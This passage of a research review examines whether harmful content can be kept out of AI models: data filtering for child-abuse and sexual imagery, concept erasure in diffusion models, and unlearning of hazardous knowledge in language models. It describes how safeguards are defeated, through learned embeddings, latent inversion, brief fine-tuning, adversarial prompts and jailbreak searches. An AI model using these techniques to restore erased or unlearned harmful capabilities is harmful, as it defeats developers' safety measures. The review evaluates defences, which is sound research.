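Later tests found little difference between 2.1 and the older version 1.4. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, gave both models thousands of prompts likely to produce unsafe pictures. Version 2.1 produced about 4% fewer nude pictures overall, but 16% more on one of the four sets of prompts. This is weak evidence about filtering in general, because version 2.1 also used a different component to interpret prompts. The comparison also left out version 2.0, so it does not show how well that version's much stricter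 filter worked.

### Illegal images in LAION-5B

The Stable Diffusion models were trained on parts of LAION-5B, a public list of 5.8 billion links to images with their captions. LAION had tried to filter out illegal material before publishing the dataset in 2022. Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* reported in December 2023 that the dataset still contained many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse.

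Thiel, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, began with images that LAION's own classifier had marked as unsafe and compared them with hashes of known abuse images. An article in the AI Incident Database says the search covered more than 32 million entries and found 1,008 confirmed abuse images, which the researchers called "a significant undercount". The team did not view the images. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where possible.

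LAION withdrew the dataset at once and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It had compared the whole dataset with 16.2 million hashes from child-protection organisations, and more from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links. LAION calls this an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. But the bound applies only to images its partners already knew about, so the dataset could still contain others. LAION concluded that current filters are not reliable enough without hash lists.

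Cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on it. The Stanford report recommended that developers stop distributing such models where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) notes that Runway, an AI company that had worked with Stability AI, removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face around the time of the re-release. Removing the model makes it harder to find but does not delete existing copies.

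### The composition problem

A model trained without any abusive images could still combine harmless subjects into a harmful picture. This composition problem results from an ability that makes image models useful. A model can draw an astronaut riding a horse without having seen a picture of one, because it has learned separately what astronauts, horses and riding look like.

Child-safety groups therefore ask developers to do more than remove illegal images. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), which the child-protection non-profit Thorn wrote with All Tech Is Human and several AI companies, recommends that developers address the risk of having depictions of children and adult sexual content in the same training data. A later Thorn guide recommends separating the two in images, video and audio. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow the 2024 recommendations.

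A developer could satisfy this request by removing adult sexual content, as Stability AI tried to do, or by removing images of children. Removing sexual content could help prevent sexual pictures of both children and real adults, while removing images of children does nothing to prevent those of adults. Creţu and colleagues nevertheless tested removing images of children, because "person under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". OpenAI went further with one version of GLIDE and removed all images of people from the training data. Its researchers then could not get the model to draw people, but few customers would want such a model.

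### Models trained without most pictures of children

Creţu and colleagues trained small image models from scratch on two public datasets, with and without filtering out pictures of children. They used the Stable Diffusion 1 design and the most sensitive detector that was practical to run. On CC3M, with 2.3 million images, the filter removed 27% of the data. By their estimates, only about a quarter of the removed images showed a child, and roughly 9,800 pictures of children remained. On LAION-Face, with 34 million images, about 519,000 pictures of children remained.

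Testing whether the models could produce abuse images would have been illegal and unethical. The researchers instead asked for pictures of a child wearing glasses, which, like an abuse image, require a model to combine two subjects, and paid people to judge the results.

With straightforward prompts, a user of the filtered models would need 12 attempts on CC3M and nine on LAION-Face for a 95% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of between 22% and 24% per picture. More adversarial prompting reduced the attempts needed to nine on CC3M and seven on LAION-Face.

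Creţu and colleagues take the lower number for LAION-Face as a sign that filtering works less well on larger datasets. That is plausible, but the filter also caught a smaller share of the children in LAION-Face, an estimated 87% against 94%, and every picture in the dataset has a face. Either of these differences, or the dataset's size, could have made the task easier.

Filtering made the children in the pictures look older. Judges estimated their average age at between seven and eight for the unfiltered models and about 15 for the filtered ones. The number of attempts therefore understates the filter's effect, because a picture of an apparent teenager counted as a full success.

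Fine-tuning undid most of the effect of filtering. After 16 minutes of further training on 1,000 pictures of children, using a single graphics processor, the filtered CC3M model needed only one more attempt than the unfiltered model, and the filtered LAION-Face model needed no more than its unfiltered version. The children in the filtered models' pictures still looked about three years older than those in the unfiltered models' pictures. Filtering made no significant difference when the researchers adapted the models to depict a particular child, though this test involved only three children and five judges.

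A perfect filter would not have solved the problem for open-weight models, because users can fine-tune them. To imitate such a filter, researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a Pokémon character that did not exist when the model was trained. No prompt they tried made the original model draw the character. After they fine-tuned it on 200 pictures, 87 of 100 attempts showed the character wearing glasses. Complete removal may therefore work well against users who can only write prompts, but children are much harder to keep out of a dataset than a new cartoon character.

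Removed knowledge was much harder to restore to the filtered biology models in *Deep Ignorance*. One likely reason is that a biology exam tests many separate facts, while pictures of one subject have a lot in common, so a few hundred examples can teach a model what that subject looks like.

The filter also affected legitimate pictures. On LAION-Face, the model trained on filtered data was worse at drawing playgrounds, and its pictures of women looked more like paintings. On both datasets, the prompt "mother" produced older women. A filter that wrongly removed fewer images fixed some of these problems on LAION-Face but created new ones on CC3M, including fewer recognisable playgrounds.

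### What remains unmeasured

Glasses may be a poor stand-in for sexual content. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that abuse images are more complex, so their filtered models might be worse at producing them than the results suggest. The study also tested only filtering, whereas a hosted service would normally check prompts and outputs as well. Needing 12 attempts instead of two or three might matter more if each attempt risked a ban. Nobody appears to have measured filtering together with these checks.

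There also seems to be no controlled test, with published figures, of removing adult sexual content from the training data of a large modern image model. OpenAI's GLIDE experiment had the right design, but OpenAI published no figures, and the Stable Diffusion versions differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of filtering. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) reports that leading companies have filtered several training datasets for abuse material, but it relies partly on the companies' own data, which Thorn did not verify. The report also says that more companies need to address the composition problem.

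Independent testing is difficult because a tester who produced abuse images could be committing a crime. Thorn wants partnerships between companies and public bodies that would allow lawful tests. In December, Thorn (2025) announced a safety protocol for training, releasing and hosting models, written with the UK's AI Security Institute.

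## Can a concept be erased from a trained image model?

A developer who decides to filter training data after an image model is finished has to train the model again. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time. Concept erasure takes much less computing because it changes an existing model, often within minutes. Researchers have used it to target nudity, violence, artists' styles and everyday objects, mostly in Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022.

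### How a prompt steers the picture

At each step t, often one of 50, a diffusion model predicts the noise in the unfinished picture xₜ. It does this twice, once with the user's prompt c, giving ε(xₜ, c, t), and once without any prompt, giving ε(xₜ, t). The difference between the two predictions is the prompt's contribution, and the program exaggerates it:

guided prediction = ε(xₜ, t) + α[ε(xₜ, c, t) − ε(xₜ, t)]

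The number α is greater than 1, often 7.5. In a made-up example with one number instead of the thousands in a real prediction, if the model predicts 5 without a prompt and 7 with "a church", the guided prediction is 5 + 7.5 × (7 − 5) = 20. Removing that noise moves the picture strongly towards a church.

The prompt enters the model through its cross-attention layers. A text encoder first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning. In each cross-attention layer, one matrix of weights, Wₖ, converts the embedding into a "key", and another, Wᵥ, into a "value". Each region of the unfinished picture has a "query". The better a region's query matches a token's key, the more of that token's value the layer adds to the region. This is how "red" in "a red bus" can colour the bus and leave the road grey.

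### Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota and colleagues' method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), trains the model to steer away from a concept when a user asks for it. The aim is to change the probability of producing a picture x from P(x) to P′(x), where

P′(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c | x)^η

Here c is the concept, P(c | x) is the probability that picture x shows it, η sets the strength of the erasure, and ∝ means "is proportional to". With η = 1, the penalty for a picture that is 90% likely to show the concept is 90 times the penalty for one that is 1% likely to show it.

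Expressed as noise predictions, this gives the training target:

ε′(xₜ, c, t) → ε(xₜ, t) − η[ε(xₜ, c, t) − ε(xₜ, t)]

The predictions marked ε come from a frozen copy of the original model, and ε′ comes from the copy being trained. In the church example with η = 1, the target is 5 − 2 = 3. When a user later asks for a church, guidance amplifies the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt. If the prediction without a prompt is still 5, the result is 5 + 7.5 × (3 − 5) = −10, which pushes the picture away from churches.

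The method needs no outside pictures. The copy being trained makes an unfinished picture from the concept's name, and the frozen copy makes its two predictions. The program then adjusts the first copy's weights to bring ε′ closer to the target, and repeats these steps 1,000 times.

The developer also chooses which weights to change. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, so it mostly affects prompts that name the concept, which suits erasing an artist's style. ESD-u changes the other layers and suits erasing nudity, which can appear in a picture even if the prompt never mentions it.

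Gandikota and colleagues tested ESD-u with 4,703 prompts from I2P, a collection that tends to produce inappropriate pictures. The original model produced 796 pictures with exposed body parts, and the edited model produced 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, produced 417. In a test of artists' styles, 13 people rated how likely a picture was to be by the same artist as five real works, on a scale from 1 to 5. Imitations from the original model averaged 3.21, and those from ESD-x averaged 1.12.

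Objects were harder to erase. The researchers erased ten kinds of object, one at a time, and used a classifier to check whether pictures still showed them. The average recognition rate fell from 78.2% to 12.6% for the erased objects, but it also fell from 78.2% to 63.2% for the others. Churches were still recognized in 54.2% of pictures, sometimes missing only their crosses. Raising η, which sets the strength of erasure, from 1 to 10 increased the reduction in nudity from 83% to 92%, but it also increased the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects from 7% to 34%.

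Gandikota and colleagues also claimed that users could not bypass the erasure even if they had the weights. If that were true, developers could safely release a model with a concept erased to anyone.

### Unified Concept Editing

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes the cross-attention weights directly, without training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, start with a list E of concepts to edit and a list P of concepts to preserve. They look for a new matrix W that minimises

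Σᵢ ‖W cᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σⱼ ‖W cⱼ − W₀ cⱼ‖²

W₀ is the original matrix, cᵢ is the embedding of a concept in E, and cⱼ is the embedding of a concept in P. vᵢ* is the target output for the edited concept, and ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two lists of numbers. The first sum makes the edited concepts produce their target outputs, and the second keeps the preserved concepts as they were.

To erase an artist's style, the developer sets vᵢ* = W₀ c*, where c* is the embedding of a replacement such as "art". The artist's name then has the same effect as the word "art". For nudity, the replacement is an empty prompt.

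A sum of squares like this has a minimum that a computer can calculate in one go:

W = (Σᵢ vᵢ* cᵢᵀ + Σⱼ W₀ cⱼ cⱼᵀ)(Σᵢ cᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σⱼ cⱼ cⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that each product is a matrix, and ⁻¹ means the matrix inverse. *Empty SPACE* (2026) explains that, in practice, the formula needs a further term to guarantee that the inverse exists. The program does the calculation for both Wₖ and Wᵥ, and the whole edit takes less than a minute.

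In the same test with ten objects, UCE reduced recognition of the erased object to 2.6% and left the others at 79.8%. It reduced nudity by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u. It could erase 100 artists at once with little loss of image quality. Erasing 500 ruined the model's images in general, which Gandikota and colleagues take as a sign that a model needs a critical mass of artists to produce good images.

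### Steering during generation

Some methods leave the model's weights unchanged and intervene while it generates an image. Safe Latent Diffusion, for example, subtracts an unwanted concept's contribution at each step, much as ESD does in training. *Concept Corrector* (2025) describes a program that checks the unfinished image at two points and corrects it if the concept has started to appear.

Chen and colleagues compared 13 methods of both kinds, counting different settings separately. They tried to suppress nudity, violence and horror together, and counted how many of the original model's unsafe pictures each method prevented. They then repeated the test with adversarial prompts, which an automated tool wrote to bring out unsafe content.

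| Method | When it acts | Unsafe pictures prevented, ordinary test prompts | Unsafe pictures prevented, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | During generation | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | Before release | 70.6% | 94.0% |
| SalUn | Before release | 64.0% | 55.9% |
| MACE | Before release | 33.5% | 85.0% |
| UCE | Before release | 26.1% | 45.6% |
| ESD-u | Before release | 5.4% | 24.4% |

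The tool did not need access to the edited models and used the same prompts against all of them, so an attacker who adapts to one method might do better. AdvUnlearn probably did well because its developers trained it against adversarial prompts.

ESD-u's poor result is surprising, given its success against nudity in the original tests. Chen and colleagues suggest that methods like ESD need different settings for each concept, and here ESD-u had to suppress 14 keywords at once.

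For a hosted service, steering during generation may therefore be better than changing the weights. It requires no training, and the operator can adjust its strength, although the strongest setting noticeably reduced image quality. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the steering code, so only a change to the weights could restrain them.

### Avoidance or removal

A model edited to erase a concept might lose the ability to draw it, or might only stop responding to its name. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) describes these as two mechanisms. Destruction-based removal makes the model unlikely to draw the concept whatever the input. Guidance-based avoidance interferes with how a prompt steers the model, but the model can still draw the concept.

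Researchers used seven methods to erase ten objects and three artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then looked for remaining traces. One probe used textual inversion, a common way to personalise an image model. Given pictures of a subject, a program searches for an embedding, a sort of invented word, that makes the model draw that subject. Another probe had the original model start a picture of the erased concept, then gave the unfinished picture to the edited model. A third added extra noise at each step of generation, which might lead the model to produce pictures it otherwise wouldn't.

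The table shows how often a classifier recognised the concept in the results. The last column gives accuracy on unrelated concepts, where higher is better.

| Method | Concept's name | Learned embedding | Unfinished picture, 10 of 50 steps done | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
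| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

All five methods look successful if the model is tested only with the concept's name. The other probes suggest that UCE and ESD mostly teach the model to avoid the concept. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at drawing the concept, comes closest to removing it. So does STEREO, which searches for adversarial prompts and trains against them, although it often finished a picture that the original model had started. Both methods did far more damage to unrelated concepts.

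The replacement images fit this explanation. When prompted for the erased concept, models edited with gradient ascent tended to produce one closely related alternative, while ESD models produced a wide variety of images, as if the prompt had contained no clear instruction.

Even the stronger methods left some traces of the erased concept. In individual cases, adding extra noise brought back a church that neither a learned embedding nor an adversarial prompt could recover. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend testing erasure with several kinds of probe, because a method that resists one kind may still fail another.

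### Embeddings and reference pictures

*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) reported that learned embeddings could bring back concepts that seven methods, including ESD, had supposedly erased. This contradicted the claim, made about five months earlier, that users with the weights could not get around ESD.

Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, measured how much the type of input affects concept erasure. They erased ten concepts, such as "airplane" and "dog", from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD, UCE and Receler (which includes training against adversarial prompts). They then used an object detector to check how often the erased concepts reappeared.

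They tested inverted latents as well as prompts and learned embeddings. A latent is the compressed form in which Stable Diffusion processes a picture. Inversion runs the noise-removal process backwards from an existing picture to find starting noise that would produce it. Image-editing tools use inversion to change part of a picture while keeping the rest.

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
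| Ordinary prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Latent inverted with the original model, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Latent inverted with the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

Without erasure, ordinary prompts produced the concept 96.1% of the time. Receler was effective against text prompts and embeddings from the original model, but much less effective when the tester could learn an embedding on the erased model itself, which requires access to the weights.

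The results for inverted latents are weaker evidence that the model can still draw the concept unaided, because the starting noise already contains information about an image of it. They matter more for editing services, where a user may upload a photograph and ask for a sexual version of it. A service that tests erasure only with written prompts could badly overestimate its protection.

Weng and colleagues also built a defence that finds the part of the unfinished image linked to the concept and replaces it with fresh noise. In the hardest test, the defence reduced how often the concept reappeared from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, and from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE. Because it runs during generation, anyone with the model's weights could leave it out.

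### Training the concept back in

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tested whether brief fine-tuning could reverse ESD and UCE. They erased ten objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tried two ways of restoring them. One reversed ESD's training target to steer the model towards the concept. The other used DreamBooth, a standard tool for teaching an image model a particular subject from a few pictures.

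| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | After reversed ESD | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

The percentages show how often a classifier recognised the object. Reversed ESD took about 200 training steps and DreamBooth 500. In a timing test on one of the objects, each took less than seven minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

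Liu and Zhang conclude that the concepts remained in the models in a suppressed form. The DreamBooth results do not establish this on their own, because the tool supplies new pictures and the model may have learned the object again. Creţu and colleagues needed only 200 pictures to teach the same version of Stable Diffusion a cartoon character it had never seen. But Reversed ESD restored ESD's erased objects to their original level, which is easier to explain if the model still had much of its ability to produce them.

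Either explanation is a problem for a developer who wants to release the weights. A determined user can undo the erasure in a few minutes on a gaming computer, so it will at most slow that user down.

### Damage to other pictures

Erasure may also give legitimate users worse pictures of subjects that nobody meant to remove. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a benchmark called SEE, whose 5,056 prompts combine 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials, such as "a small red wooden car". The paper tests six methods, including ESD, UCE, MACE and AdvUnlearn.

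After erasure, the concepts that should have disappeared, including variants such as "red car", still appeared in 23% to 34% of pictures. The concepts that should have survived appeared in only 53% to 67%, compared with 92% before erasure. The drop was largest for concepts most similar to the erased one. For example, erasing "blue couch" with any of the methods left the model unable to produce a blue chair.

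Erasing a broad category from a model hardly affected its ability to draw members of that category. In seven of the 11 categories, models still produced the erased category more than 80% of the time when the prompt named a member of it, whichever of the six erasure methods was used. For example, a model with "vehicle" erased would still draw a bicycle. A developer who erases a general term to prevent misuse may therefore leave many specific ones working. Erasing the variants one after another worked better than erasing the general term alone or all the variants at once.

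Erasure also made models more likely to apply a description to the wrong object. For example, one prompt for a wooden bench and a bird produced a wooden bird. When a prompt described an erased object and also named a second object, the description was applied to the second object in 52% to 61% of pictures, compared with 35% before erasure.

*Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) examined this kind of damage across 17 methods and variants for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. It measured erasure with 200 prompts from I2P. It used harmless prompts, such as "a green banana and a brown dog", to test composition, which is the ability to combine objects, colours, positions and numbers correctly.

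| Method | Nudity prompts successfully suppressed | Change in composition score |
|---|---|---|
| EraseDiff | 100% | −83.7% |
| SalUn | 100% | −48.2% |
| ResAlign, quality-preserving version | 100% | −2.8% |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| UCE | 93.5% | +1.2% |
| ESD | 93.0% | −10.5% |
| MACE | 89.5% | −16.6% |
| SPM | 59.0% | +0.4% |

Performance fell most on spatial relations, with an average loss of 41% on prompts about where objects should be. Some of the models that scored perfectly on nudity had largely stopped working. SalUn, for example, often drew repetitive backgrounds such as brick walls, which pass a nudity test because they contain no people.

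Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between erasure and composition, but in their results the methods ACE and ResAlign are clear exceptions. The trade-off may be stronger for erasure that has to withstand attack. Their 200 prompts were ordinary, but when Lu and colleagues tested erasure against learned embeddings and extra noise, the two methods that resisted best also did the most damage to unrelated concepts.

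Some researchers are trying to repair composition directly. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (2026) presents a method that removes the concept from the prompt's embeddings, then adjusts the embeddings in the early steps of generation so that each remaining description stays attached to the right noun. Like other methods that act during generation, it would suit a hosted service better than an open-weight model.

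### Newer image models

Nearly all these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Saha and colleagues found similar side effects in versions 1.5 and 2.1, but those models have much the same design. Stable Diffusion 3 and many other recent models use flow matching, which means they predict a velocity (the direction in which to move from noise towards a picture) instead of the noise itself. They also tend to use a transformer, the type of network behind language models, in place of the older U-Net.

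ESD cannot be applied to these models unchanged, and *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) calls it "fundamentally incompatible" with Stable Diffusion 3. But the idea behind it can be adapted, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version that steers velocity predictions away from the concept. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) approaches erasure in flow-matching models by rewarding the right outputs.

Erasure results from older models are a poor guide to how newer ones will behave. The erasure method SalUn badly damaged Stable Diffusion 1.4 in Komaei Koma and colleagues' tests. On Stable Diffusion 3, *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports that SalUn had an erasure rate of 92.75% and that the resulting images matched their prompts slightly better than the original model's did. The tests differ, so the newer model's design may not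 be the only reason for the better result.

The same paper introduces a method called CeFlune, which raised the erasure rate on Stable Diffusion 3 from 31.42% to 96.83%. The CLIP score, an automated measure of how well pictures match their prompts, fell only from 25.37 to 24.83, but a small difference in CLIP score can accompany a lot of damage. In Lu and colleagues' tests, STEREO scored only about two points below UCE on unrelated concepts, 29.0 against 31.2, while a classifier recognised the right object 22 percentage points less often.

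The best case for durable erasure in current models comes from Kumar, Joly and colleagues' *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026). They noticed that in recent models, all information from the prompt must pass through a narrow layer between the text encoder and the image generator. Their method, BLOCK, replaces this layer with a transcoder, a small network that reproduces the layer's output from many separate features. For each token, the transcoder keeps only the strongest features and sets the rest to zero. The developer finds the features that respond to the unwanted concept and disables them.

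Training the transcoder does not involve running the image generator, so the method needs little compute even for very large models. Kumar and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 3.5, on the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1-dev, and on two versions of Infinity, which builds pictures from tokens instead of removing noise. On FLUX, its accuracy in removing artists' styles was up to 21 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods, and it did less damage to other subjects. They also report that it withstood adversarial prompts and that developers could use it to remove one concept after another.

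Kumar and colleagues argue that the erasure persists even if a user has the weights, because the model cannot work without the transcoder. Deleting it would leave the generator without a prompt. This is an advantage over an add-on that users can detach, but someone with the weights can also retrain the model or replace one of its layers. The generator behind the transcoder is unchanged and can presumably still draw the concept if it receives the right signal, so BLOCK seems to steer the model away from the concept rather than remove it.

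The original weights of FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 are also already public, so people can use those instead of trying to undo the erasure in an edited copy. Erasure can restrain people who hold the weights only if the developer applies it before the first release. Even then, it would have to survive the kind of fine-tuning that reversed ESD and UCE in less than seven minutes.

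## Can knowledge be removed from a trained language model?

A developer who finds dangerous knowledge in a finished language model can use unlearning to suppress it in a few hundred training steps, which takes far less compute than filtering the data and pretraining again. But the model may still hold that knowledge in its weights even when it no longer answers questions about it. The same doubt applies to concept erasure in image models.

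### The WMDP benchmark

Researchers usually judge unlearning with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. O'Brien and colleagues used its biology questions to test filtered models. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wanted to measure dangerous knowledge without publishing it, so the questions in *The WMDP Benchmark* cover facts that lead up to that knowledge, lie close to it or form one component of it. The conference version has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry.

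To check that these questions are a fair stand-in, Li and colleagues also tested models on 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to release. The models scored about the same on the unreleased questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

### Representation misdirection

Li and colleagues also introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which later studies often use as a baseline. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. RMU fine-tunes the model so that when the text is hazardous, the activations at one early layer are useless to later layers.

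The developer needs two collections of text. For biology, Li and colleagues' "forget set" consisted of the scientific papers behind the WMDP questions. Their "retain set" was a collection of ordinary Wikipedia articles. On the forget set, training minimises

L_forget = average over tokens t of ‖M(t) − c·u‖²

Here M(t) is the vector of activations for token t in the model being trained. The program picks a random unit vector u at the start and never changes it. The number c sets how large the activations should become.

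Suppose each token had only two activations, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 6.5. Training would then push the activations for every hazardous token towards c × u = (3.9, 5.2). Later layers could no longer distinguish one pathogen from another, and their inputs would be much larger than usual. Li and colleagues found that the target's size matters more than its direction. An earlier version of the method steered activations in a chosen direction, and a random one worked just as well.

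On the retain set, training minimises

L_retain = average over tokens t of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖²

where M₀(t) is the list of activations in a frozen copy of the original model. This keeps the model's processing of harmless text as it was. The full loss is

L = L_forget + α·L_retain

A smaller α disrupts the model's handling of hazardous subjects more thoroughly but does more damage on other subjects. For Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, Li and colleagues set α to 1,200 and changed weights in only three layers.

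The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU. The last four rows come from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects.

| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 | 31.2 | 75.3 | 30.7 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 | 28.2 | 49.7 | 29.0 |
| All of MMLU | 58.1 | 57.1 | 72.6 | 70.6 |
| College biology | 68.1 | 63.2 | 88.9 | 84.0 |
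| Virology | 52.4 | 25.9 | 57.2 | 22.3 |
| Computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |

Accuracy fell sharply in the subjects closest to those targeted for removal, which the overall MMLU score doesn't show. Both models dropped to about chance accuracy on introductory virology. Training on Wikipedia articles gives a model little information about how to separate ordinary virology from dangerous virology. Li and colleagues tried retain sets of ordinary biology and computing, but RMU worked less well with them because the model relearned some of the knowledge RMU was meant to remove.

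One research team left chemistry knowledge in language models because they were unsure that unlearning it would do more good than harm. For biology and cybersecurity, they suggested keeping the original model available to approved researchers.

### Circuit breaking

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) adapted this approach to stop harmful answers in general, using harmful responses instead of scientific papers as training examples. They deleted the user's request from many of these examples because a model given the request would start to refuse and would not produce the activations they wanted to disrupt.

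Their main method, representation rerouting, has no random target. It minimises

max(0, cos(M(t), M₀(t)))

where cos is the cosine similarity between the new activations and the original ones. It equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore turns the activations away from the direction that used to lead to a harmful answer, and stops once they are at right angles to it. A retain loss like RMU's protects harmless conversations. It has no weight at the start of training and equal weight with the rerouting loss by the end.

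Zou and colleagues tested their method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that already had refusal training, using plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. The method cut the average success rate from 38.1% to 3.8% and barely changed the model's conversation score. They say the method removes the model's ability to produce harmful outputs, a stronger claim than these tests can support.

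### Why a low score is not enough

An unlearned model may fail WMDP because it lacks the answers or because the scrambled activations keep it from using them. To find out which, Li and colleagues trained probes to read the right answers from the activations of RMU models, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for jailbreaks on one biology and one cybersecurity prompt. The search jailbroke the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500.

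One would also expect both results if RMU hides knowledge well. A probe reads activations, which RMU scrambles, so it can miss information that remains in the weights. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) describes RMU as acting much like a switch that, once certain keywords reveal a hazardous subject, distorts the model's activations for every later token in the prompt. Li and colleagues themselves found that fine-tuning on hacking texts restored a model's cybersecurity score, and said that RMU did not protect open-weight models against this.

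Hidden knowledge can also be recovered without changing the weights. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) discusses REBEL, a system in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites prompts, and which recovered the target knowledge from models that had done well on standard unlearning tests. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) found that many unlearning methods failed when the test included earlier conversation or prompted the model to correct itself. Stronger unlearning held up better but made the model's answers worse.

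*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) proposes placing related questions and answers in the prompt that get gradually closer to the forbidden subject. The closest ones imitate a user who already knows part of a dangerous field and wants help with the rest, which is a more realistic form of misuse than asking isolated exam questions.

### Training on some facts and testing others

Fine-tuning is a more powerful way to look for hidden knowledge, but a model retrained on the forbidden facts may simply have learned them again, as with DreamBooth.

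Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by using facts that reveal nothing about one another. For example, knowing the dates of other events does not help a model work out that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. They divided such facts into five sets of 157 and applied unlearning to all five. They then fine-tuned the model on four sets (628 facts) and tested it on the fifth. If the model recovered the remaining 157 answers, it must have kept them through unlearning.

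Their measure was

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Deeb and Roger tested RMU and two other methods, mainly on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Gradient difference trains the model to get worse at predicting the forget set and better at predicting the retain set. The third method trains it on wrong answers. For facts from pretraining, including WMDP questions, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. Stronger unlearning did not help much. Even when they set RMU so high that accuracy on unrelated questions fell to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the historical dates.

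A model that had lost the facts could still guess some answers correctly, so its recovery rate would not be zero. If the original model scored 70%, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of about 36%, still far below 88%.

The results differed for the birthdays of invented people, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but it stayed high for RMU. Unlearning experiments that use newly taught facts may therefore overstate how well a method works on knowledge from pretraining.

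A method could pass the test by hiding each fact in a different part of the network, so that uncovering some would not uncover the rest. The test also needs facts that are independent of one another, which makes it unsuitable for a skill such as programming. It is therefore more useful for checking whether a model has forgotten facts about pathogens than whether it has lost the ability to hack.

### Eight methods against eleven attacks

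Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They ran five attacks that change only the prompt and six that tamper with the model's activations or weights. The table shows the score on WMDP biology after unlearning and after the most successful attack of each kind.

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation score, out of 10 |
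|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

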